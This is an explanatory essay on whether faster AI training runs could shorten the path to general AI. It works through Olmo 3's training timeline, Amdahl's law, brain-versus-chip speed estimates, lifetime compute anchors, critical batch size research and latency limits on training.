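# Whether faster training runs can shorten the time needed to build general AI

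## What a training run is, and three meanings of "faster"

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. To build such a system, developers set up a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers, using recorded data or practice, until the outputs are good. This process is called training, and one continuous stretch of it is a training run. For the largest models, a run lasts months. Some people expect better hardware to cut those months to days, and to shorten the wait for general AI similarly, because transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Others answer that much of learning is spent waiting for an experiment to finish, a customer to reply, or somebody to collect the data.

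### How training works

A model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. The larger version of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion. Developers often publish only a price for such a model, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also gives the time each stage took.

Training starts with predicting recorded data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Given "She put the kettle on the", a half-trained model might assign a probability of 20 percent to "stove" as the next word. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word, here −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The computer calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers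 the error. On the next pass, the probability might be 22 percent and the error 1.51.

A correction that helps with kettles may do harm elsewhere. So the computer averages the corrections over a large batch of examples before it changes the parameters once:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average slope of the error over the batch)

The factor η, called the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Thousands of chips can work on one batch in parallel, but each update must wait for the previous one to finish because the slope depends on the current parameters. This makes each update a serial step. Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which required nearly 690,000 consecutive updates. The run took 44.5 days, including crashes, or between five and six seconds per update.

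Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't require a recorded answer for the model to imitate. The model acts, receives a score, and is updated towards actions that scored well. Suppose the task is 17 × 24 and the model produces eight worked attempts. A checking program finds that three end with 408 and five end with a different number. The update makes the steps in the three successful attempts more probable and the steps in the other five less probable. Each attempt is an episode, and a batch contains many episodes on many problems.

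An update can't use an episode until the episode has been scored. For multiplication, that takes seconds. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that AI succeeded quickly in chess and Go because a computer can make the moves at almost no cost and a simple function determines the winner. Learning to drive on real roads has neither advantage.

### One run, one cycle, the calendar

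"Faster training" can mean a shorter training run, a shorter development cycle, or less calendar time until general AI exists.

The length of a run is measured in wall-clock time, which is the time that passes from start to finish, regardless of how much computation the chips do. For Olmo 3, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Training the model to predict recorded data took 47 of those days, including two short final stages on selected material and long documents. The other nine went to fine-tuning on worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. A larger model needs more time and chips. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 90 days on 4,096 chips for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

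Even for a single run, "faster" needs a definition, because training has no natural end point. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and got a better model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines speed for its competition as the time a method takes, on fixed hardware, to reach a target error rate on examples outside the training data. Under that definition, a run that stops early with a worse model doesn't count as faster.

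Chips and algorithms have improved steadily since 2020, but developers have generally not used these gains to finish training runs sooner. The research group Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since then, each among the five largest by computation when it appeared, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

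A development cycle is everything between one model generation and the next: experiments, data preparation, the main run, and testing. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, divides the cycle into improving the software and retraining the model. By Forethought's figures, a leading model in early 2025 took about three months to train, and frontier releases were one to two years apart. Forethought also says that a developer whose methods become twice as efficient can either train an equally good model in half the time, provided the work spreads over enough chips, or train a smarter one in the same time.

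That choice affects how long it takes to build general AI. If general AI is eight generations away and each cycle lasts 180 days, the wait is just under four years. Shorter runs reduce part of each cycle. Better models from runs of unchanged length might cut the number of generations to six, which would save almost a year. If hurried runs produce weaker models, each cycle gets shorter but more cycles are needed.

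### Amdahl's law

How much a shorter run does for the cycle is a matter of arithmetic. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and it applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle spent on the run, s is the factor by which the run speeds up, and S is the resulting speed-up of the whole cycle. If a run takes 60 days of a 180-day cycle, p is one third. Making that run ten times faster reduces the cycle to 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7, of its original length, so S is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

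| Speed-up of the run | Days for the run | Days for the cycle | Speed-up of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 180 | 1 |
| 2 times | 30 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 6 | 126 | 1.43 |
| 100 times | 0.6 | 120.6 | 1.49 |
| instant | 0 | 120 | 1.5 |

Making runs ten times faster gives nearly all the possible benefit. Over eight such cycles, it cuts the wait from almost four years to two years and nine months, and instant runs would save only another 48 days. The maximum speed-up is even smaller with Forethought's figures, which assume a three-month run in a cycle of one to two years. Even if training took no time, the whole cycle would be only 1.14 to 1.33 times faster.

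The formula rests on two assumptions. One is that each part of the cycle starts only when the previous part ends. In practice, as Forethought acknowledges, researchers keep improving the software while the next model trains. If that work would take until autumn anyway, finishing the run in July instead of August saves no time, and the formula overstates the benefit.

The other assumption is that speeding up the run does not shorten the remaining 120 days, which may understate the time saved. Those days can include several kinds of work.

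Design comes first, and much of it happens on small models. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of at most 7 billion parameters. The 56 days exclude any substantial new research idea. Many small models score no better than chance on tests of mathematics or code, so the team had to build substitute measures before it could tell whether a change helped.

Developers spend much of the time waiting for results. They have little theory to guide their choice of settings for the later training stages, so they try several and compare. For one stage of Olmo 3, the team tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating and merging the results. Faults also cause delays. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability in the system.

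Preparing data is another part of the cycle. To assemble 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, the Olmo team had to remove duplicates and convert a large stock of academic papers into plain text. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks and build practice environments around existing software, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes. The cycle ends with testing the finished model for ability and safety.

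Some of the work outside the main training run is also computation. An experiment with a small model is itself a training run, so a faster chip shortens it too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. These figures measure spending rather than time, but they suggest that faster chips could shorten at least some of the work outside the main run.

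Suppose 60 of the example's remaining 120 days consist of waiting for experiments on the same chips. Then p is two thirds, and chips ten times faster reduce the cycle to 72 days, a speed-up of 2.5 instead of 1.43. If the 120 days consist of phone calls, contracts and field trials, the speed-up stays at 1.43.

Two rival claims about how to reach general AI sooner depend on this division. One is that most of the cycle is spent waiting for computation, so faster training would shorten most of it. The other is that feedback and data from the world limit progress, and faster chips can't make them arrive sooner.

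Some people in the industry support the view that computation is the main limit on progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times faster. The researchers thought the computation available for experiments would probably still limit progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue instead that people acquire most valuable skills through one experience after another, and that this sequence, "not the computation", determines how fast they learn.

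Amdahl's law would also limit the speedup if AI took over the research itself. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems make AI research hundreds and then thousands of times faster. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI gives little help with just ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work stays as slow as before, and progress can accelerate at most a hundredfold.

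A commenter replied that the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition better than people at all of these activities, so there is no slow remainder. Computation could still limit it, the commenter added, but a researcher with far better judgement might get a hundred times more out of the same chips. The essay's author conceded that the objection had rested largely on a misreading of the scenario's milestones, but did not concede that anyone had properly listed what goes into building a model. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about how large the slow remainder is, which is an empirical question.

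### How much a general AI must be able to do

The time needed to build general AI also depends on how it is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, but excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. That gap bears on training speed because a model that retains nothing from its own experience can gain lasting knowledge and skills only through a training run.

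Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises that wording because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. The paper favours definitions based on learning, where a natural measure is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

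Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a much stricter standard, taken from the forecasting contest they entered. It requires AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They interpret that cost as $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost. A machine as intelligent as a person that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not meet the standard if it needed outsized computing resources.

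The definition of general AI can affect a forecast more than anything else in it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten conditional probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance of general AI by 2043. Three of the ten concern running costs (16 percent), cheap and capable robots (60 percent) and the mass production of chips and power (46 percent). A definition that requires only cognitive ability, regardless of running cost or number of copies, removes all three, and the other seven multiply to about 9 percent. Removing the robot step alone raises the result only to 0.7 percent. The inputs are guesses from 2023, but the more than twentyfold difference between 0.4 and 9 percent comes entirely from the change in definition.

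Physical work matters more to the speed of training than that figure suggests. A model can attempt a multiplication thousands of times in parallel within seconds, but a robot that learns to stock shelves by stocking them can practise only as fast as its arms move. For a thousand robots to practise at once, somebody first has to build them.

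## What the speed gap between processors and neurons shows

The case for very fast training starts with the speed gap between transistors and neurons. A processor's clock ticks billions of times a second, and a machine that could go through a childhood at that speed would reach adulthood in about a minute.

### The comparison and its premises

Scientists have compared the speeds of processors and neurons since the first electronic computers. When computers used vacuum tubes, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch estimated that nerve cells were about a thousandth as fast as a tube. He noted that they sometimes fired 200 pulses a second but usually averaged nearer 20.

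In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann compared the time a neuron needs to fire and recover, about 15 milliseconds, with the microsecond or less needed by the tubes and transistors of the day. By his estimate, the machines were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But neurons were so small and used so little energy that a brain could still perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as a machine of the same volume or power. Von Neumann therefore expected an efficient brain to do many things at once and an efficient computer to do them one after another. He added that parallel and serial processing can't always replace each other, since some operations need the results of earlier ones.

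Processors then became faster, while neurons stayed the same speed. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 Hz (200 times a second) and that of a microprocessor at about 2 GHz (two billion times a second), which is ten million times faster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already used the 200 Hz figure in essays of the 2000s. In one of his scenarios, a mind sped up a millionfold waits a week for laboratories and couriers to deliver some proteins, which gives it the equivalent of more than 19,000 years to think.

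These passages are about computing and thinking. Applying the ratio to training takes a further step. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, and a ten-millionth of that is 63 seconds. For a machine to learn in 63 seconds what a person learns in 20 years, four things must be true:

1. Processors tick about ten million times as often as neurons fire.
2. A machine needs no more ticks in a row than a brain does for each mental step.
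3. A machine learns as much as a person from each experience.
4. Experience can reach the machine ten million times as fast.

The clock rates are the easiest of these to check, although the ratio depends on the figures chosen. McCulloch's average of 20 pulses a second would raise it to a hundred million. A 1 GHz chip and a neuron firing briefly at its maximum of 1,000 pulses a second would lower it to a million, which would still reduce the 20 years to about ten minutes. Some defenders of the comparison allow a thousand clock ticks for each firing of a neuron, which leaves a factor of 10,000 and shortens the 20 years to about 18 hours. Whether a thousand ticks is enough depends on what a chip can do in that time.

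### What a chip does in one tick

A chip does very little in one tick of its clock. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), by AI researcher Ege Erdil, gives figures for the A100, an Nvidia chip sold for AI work. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Any matrix multiplication takes the A100 at least about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks, and one that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

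A language model chains many of these together. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two successive multiplications in each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

The model can't begin a token until it has the previous one, so it writes any single text at no more than about 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million processor clock cycles.

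The equivalent count for the brain comes from the "hundred-step" argument, which the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made in 1982. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise a face or understand a short sentence in about half a second. The brain must therefore do either in roughly a hundred steps. Bostrom draws the same conclusion for anything the brain does in under a second, and thinks the number may be only a few dozen.

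The brain can do so much in so few steps because it processes many signals in parallel at each step. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* gives the example of returning a tennis serve. Signals travel from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord and the muscles. This chain is short, but the moving ball activates many light-sensitive cells at once, and these pass their signals to many kinds of neurons in parallel.

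A language model has a similar structure, with about 200 sequential steps and billions of parallel operations in each. By Erdil's figures, a step takes 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for a neuron firing at 200 Hz, so the model's steps are 50 times faster. If every matrix multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, they would be about 1,100 times faster, but most of the chip's capacity would be unused. Both ratios depend on counting a matrix multiplication and the firing of a layer of neurons as equal steps, and nobody knows whether they are equal.

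Comparing output avoids that problem. Erdil estimates that a fast typist writes about one word a second, and a model generating 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20. People speak at around two and a half words a second and read silently at around four. So the model in Erdil's example was about 20 times as fast as a typist, eight times as fast as a speaker and five times as fast as a reader. These figures are for chips from early 2024. If newer hardware raised the rate to 1,000 tokens a second, the model would write 400 times as fast as the typist, still far short of ten million times.

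Even in people, the speed of individual parts is a poor guide to how fast the whole system works. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. They consider this gap unexplained and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process so little information.

A machine also does not have to be faster than people when it first matches their ability. In the discussion below Erdil's essay, one participant recalls that chess programs on ordinary computers could play like the best humans in 1997, but only if given far more time. Deep Blue, which played at about the level of world champion Garry Kasparov that year, ran on a supercomputer. Adding layers to a language model usually improves it but always slows it down, so a developer can trade speed for quality.

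A model's thinking speed affects how long reinforcement learning takes, because the model must finish an attempt before it can get a score. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, even if the developer runs many other attempts at the same time.

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied to Erdil that no law of nature requires this. A graphics chip reuses the same arithmetic units for different parts of the network, but a machine could have a separate unit for every connection, much as a brain has a separate synapse for each. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters would then need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the successor to the A100, and would run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

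Another participant argued that the speed of light would limit such a machine. A single chip with the roughly 10^15 units needed for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and the time signals take to cross it would limit its clock speed to around 300 kHz. The engineer answered that a designer would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them, but expected that nobody would build such a machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. A large speed-up may well be physically possible, but developers have had better uses for their chips.

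### One fast mind or a thousand copies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, has argued for enormous speed-ups on some hardware and against them on other hardware. In his essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, from about 2011, he imagines a brain-like design built in specialised circuits. If such a machine could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, at billions of cycles a second, it would think a million times as fast as a person and do a year's worth of human thinking every 30 seconds.

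Cannell later came to a very different view of graphics chips. He argues that one chip can do roughly as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but has about a thousandth of the memory and of the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the chip can read stored data. Just storing a network the size of a brain would therefore take about a thousand chips.

Those chips must read through the network's parameters again at every step, and the reading takes most of the time. Once a chip has read a parameter, it can apply it to a thousand conversations in little more time than it needs for one. The thousand chips therefore run about a thousand copies of the same mind, each at roughly human speed, but they can't run one copy a thousand times faster. In Cannell's account, a million chips would run a million copies, still at human speed.

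The possible speedup depends heavily on how large the network has to be. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like approaches to AI, estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card made for video games. If Byrnes is right, one mind doesn't need a thousand chips, and Cannell's main obstacle to running it faster largely disappears. Both estimates are rough, and no experiment has settled which is closer to the truth.

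Cannell thinks it hardly matters for training whether one system runs faster or many copies run at once. A thousand copies can gather experience in parallel, and he expects them to get through the equivalent of a human lifetime in about a month. This works when the copies can learn separately and combine what they learn, as they do when a computer averages corrections over a batch, but not when each experience depends on the last.

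### A lifetime of computation

A different way to estimate training time ignores clocks and counts the total computation of a human upbringing. The researcher Ajeya Cotra included this "lifetime anchor" in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, and Byrnes examines it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Cotra takes the brain to do the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and rounds the time to adulthood up to 30 years, which is about a billion seconds:

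10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

One chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second, about the capacity of an H100, would need about 32 years to do the computation of one lifetime. Hardware that ran the simulated brain ten times as fast would need about three years. A thousand chips of the first kind would need 12 days, and a million would need 17 minutes, but only if developers could divide the lifetime among them. A child can't learn the lessons of its sixth and seventh years at the same time, because the later ones build on the earlier ones.

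Byrnes bases his own figure on AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft in 14 days of training, using 10^23 FLOP. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days, which gives about 80 seconds of simulated life per real second. Byrnes says this holds only if the brain-like method can spread its work over many chips as well as AlphaStar did.

The most obvious problem is communication between the chips. A 2015 comparison of traffic among neurons with traffic among supercomputer processors suggested that the best machines could not quite simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes replies that most connections in the brain are short. If each of 400 chips simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay inside one chip, and traffic between chips would be roughly a thousand times smaller than the comparison assumed.

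He also offers a cruder argument from clock rates. Silicon is about ten million times as fast as the brain, so even programmers who were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work would still get a hundredfold speed-up. Erdil's figures suggest that this allowance for inefficiency is not too large. One step on a graphics chip takes about 140,000 clock ticks by his estimate, which is the basis for the factor of 50.

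Byrnes concludes that training runs might add less than five years to the calendar time until transformative AI, since developers may need only one or two full-length runs. He calls this plausible, meaning he gives it a probability above 25 percent. The conclusion also assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning method that is unlike today's neural networks and that people could understand but have not yet found. Byrnes does not fully believe this assumption.

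Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She multiplied the 10^24 FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. She also noted that if the unadjusted figure were right, companies could already have trained such a system for about $10 million at 2019 prices, but none had. Byrnes answers that companies could not have used a training method that had not yet been discovered.

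### How much a brain computes

The lifetime anchor is only as reliable as the figure of 10^15, which comes from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses every second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a far higher estimate for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. They use it to calculate the cost of running an AI, but it would change estimates of training time just as much. At that rate, running one AI at human speed would take 100,000 to a million chips with the H100's capacity.

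Byrnes argues for a figure at the other end of the range, concluding that 10^14 FLOP a second is more than enough for an AI of the highest human ability. In his 2023 essay, he estimates that the brain's synapses carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second and allows one FLOP for each, since some of what a synapse does may amount to simple logic. He also argues that a machine doesn't need to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. A perfectly faithful imitation of it strained a 3 GHz computer, while imitations that were good enough ran on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s.

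The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus falls between these estimates. Byrnes reports it as 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second for a human-level AI. The table extends each estimate to a lifetime of 30 years.

| Source of the estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime | Time on 1,000 chips, if the lifetime divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 10^23 | about a day |
| Cotra | 10^15 | 10^24 | 12 days |
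| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^26 | about 10 years |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 | 3,200 to 32,000 years |

The highest estimate of the brain's computation is ten million times the lowest, so the uncertainty is as large as the gap between the clock rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They give an 80 percent chance that general AI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. They say an AI might need less than a brain because it has fewer design constraints, or more because early versions of anything are crude.

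Existing models give some reason to doubt the top of the range. By Erdil's figures, a leading language model of 2024 used between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP for each token. At 50 tokens a second, that is at most 5 × 10^13 FLOP a second, about two million times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure of 10^20. Such models could not do everything a person does, but they could already write, translate and program. A machine evidently does not need 10^20 FLOP a second for those abilities, even if a brain does.

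### How much a machine learns from each experience

The open model Olmo 3 is a test of the lifetime anchor. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP for 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, but the run did not produce general AI. The developers used about a thousand chips, which would have finished in 12 days at their full rated speed. Chips never reach that speed in a real run, and the training took 44.5 days.

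Either the brain does more computation than Cotra assumed or it learns more from the same amount. The difference in how much text people and models learn from supports the second explanation. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years, or about 1.4 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on nearly 4,000 times as many. It took in text about 430,000 times as fast as a person listening at that rate, but it used so much more text that its training run was only about 160 times shorter than the 20 years, which include time asleep.

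But words are only part of what a child takes in. If the senses gather a billion bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, 20 years of waking life bring in about 4 × 10^17 bits. Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens, at roughly 17 bits each, come to about 10^14. By this measure, the child receives several thousand times more data than the model. How much better people are at learning from data therefore depends heavily on what counts as data. For language, at least, today's models need far more examples than people do, and faster chips do not reduce the number they need.

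Byrnes expects a brain-like learning method to need about as little data as a brain does. Such a method would remove the 4,000-fold handicap, but for now it is hypothetical.

Olmo could process text so fast because the text already existed and didn't depend on anything the model did. The computer could check the predictions for every token in a document at once and handle thousands of documents in parallel. Beyond a certain batch size, however, adding more examples hardly reduces the number of updates needed.

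Much of a person's experience doesn't come in that form. A child acts, sees what happens and acts again, so the speed of learning depends on how fast the world responds. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objects on these grounds to forecasts of very rapid progress. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his view as being that faster thinking can't speed things up much because slower processes soon hold it back. The engineer who designed the millionfold machine on paper agreed that research would run into the limits of the physical world at speeds well below a millionfold. Byrnes, however, thinks videos, books and virtual environments can supply most of what a machine needs, with a little real-world practice at the end.

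Machines can think tens of times faster than people on 2024 chips, and perhaps much faster still on specialised ones. They can also run in thousands of copies, although that depends on the number of chips and has little to do with their clock rate. Neither speed nor copying makes the world respond any sooner. If a machine thought ten million times as fast as a person, a one-minute wait for a teacher's answer would be equivalent to about 19 years of human thinking time.

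## How short a single training run can be

Recorded text is the best case for fast training, because no step has to wait for a person or an experiment. The length of such a run is the product of two numbers:

run time = number of updates × time per update

Training Olmo 3 took nearly 690,000 updates at about 5.6 seconds each, which comes to 44.5 days. To finish sooner, a developer must make each update faster or use fewer updates. More chips can help with both, within limits.

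### Why larger batches stop helping

A developer with twice as many chips can process twice as many examples per update in the same time. This halves the length of the run only if the larger batch halves the number of updates needed.

Each update uses the average slope of the error over one batch to estimate the slope over all the data. Suppose the true average slope for one parameter is 1, but the slopes for individual examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. A single example then gives almost no indication of which way to move the parameter. Averaging reduces the uncertainty in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so the estimate from a batch of 100 is typically off by 1, as much as the slope itself. With a batch of 10,000, it is typically off by 0.1, which leaves little doubt about the direction. A batch of a million would take 100 times as much computation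 as a batch of 10,000 and move the parameter by nearly the same amount.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the benefit runs out. In its simplest form, their "noise scale" is the variance of the slopes divided by the square of their average, which is 10²/1², or 100, in the example. Up to about that batch size, larger batches reduce the number of updates almost in proportion. Beyond it, they reduce it very little. For a whole run, the relationship is

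(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of updates and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a given quality. S_min is the number of updates it would need with enormous batches, and E_min the number of examples it would need with tiny ones. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E equals the batch size B times S, the formula can also take this form:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

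E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Updates (minimum = 1) | Examples (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical batch size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and nearly doubles the computation. Another tenfold increase cuts the number of updates by a factor of only 1.8 and multiplies the computation by 5.5.

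The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. Developers have found batches of tens of thousands of examples effective for recognising images, and batches of more than a million time steps effective for playing the video game Dota 2. The critical size also grows during a run, because as the model improves, its remaining errors become subtler and it takes more examples to tell which change would reduce them.

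### Measurements on language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on earlier Olmo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model with 43 percent fewer updates and a slightly lower error than in the original run.

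On these models, the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Its formula is derived for a simpler update rule than the ones developers use to train language models, so it is more useful for explaining why there is a limit than for predicting what the limit is.

How the limit grows matters more for future runs than its present value. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (*Power Lines*, 2025) fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and found that the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. A run on 100 times as much text can therefore use batches about ten times as large, but it still needs about ten times as many updates in a row.

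They also quote an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million parameters, for the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum:

B = 22.9 × (training tokens)^0.47

For Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens, this gives a batch size of about 22 million tokens, nearly three times the 8 million that the team used. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that nearly three times as many chips could have finished the run in less than half the time.

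A developer can also shorten a run by training a smaller model on more text. The extra text raises the critical batch size, and each update of a smaller model takes less time. When Bergsma and colleagues trained with large batches, 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter took less time and computation than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The update rule also affects how large a batch can be before training becomes inefficient. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Two newer rules, Muon and SOAP, account for how the parameters in a matrix vary together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW got worse beyond its critical batch size, while the newer rules remained efficient with batches of up to 100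 million tokens. With batches that large, a run on 5.5 trillion tokens would need 55,000 updates instead of 690,000.

That result may not carry over fully to a model like Olmo 3. The largest models in the comparison were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. With 6 of 512 experts active, each expert receives about 1.2 percent of the batch on average, so most of the parameters are trained on much smaller batches than the reported batch size.

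*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the 2018 formula fails. According to the formula, a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same quality. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run, and with that schedule the rule held only early in training. Once the error had fallen far enough, larger batches needed less data than smaller ones. The experiments used models of up to a billion parameters, so the effect on the largest runs is uncertain. But the limit on batch size depends on the training method, and better methods have raised it.

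### The latency floor

Even with unlimited chips, an update takes a minimum amount of time. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates this minimum from latency, the delay that remains however little work a chip has to do.

The simplified model has L layers, each with two matrix multiplications, one after the other. For every update, the computer goes forward through the layers to make predictions and backward to calculate the gradients, which takes 4L multiplications in a row. If each multiplication takes at least t seconds, an update takes at least 4Lt seconds.

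The number of updates depends on the amount of data. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, or 20N/b updates with batches of b tokens. Multiplying the two gives the floor:

minimum run time = (20N/b) × 4Lt = 80·N·L·t/b

A model with 400 billion parameters and 120 layers, trained on 8 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, needs 500,000 updates. Each update includes 480 multiplications that must run one after another. With a latency of 10 microseconds per multiplication, each update takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, so the whole run takes at least 40 minutes.

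Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a latency of 9 microseconds, which lowers the minimum training time to 36 minutes. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds per matrix multiplication, and they add about the same amount for communication between chips. They think a tenfold cut in latency may be the most engineers can achieve without a radically different technology. Such a cut would bring the minimum training time below four minutes. Batches of 100 million tokens would bring it to about six minutes even at today's latency, if a model of this kind could learn efficiently from them.

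Real runs take far longer than this 36-minute minimum. The Apertus team estimated 90 days for a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, which is 3,600 times as long.

### What fills the difference

Most of the difference comes from the amount of computation. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the example run takes about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which is 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, 16,000 chips need 35 days. Finishing in 36 minutes would take 22 million chips, even if they worked as efficiently as before. SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, has about 550,000 newer and faster chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

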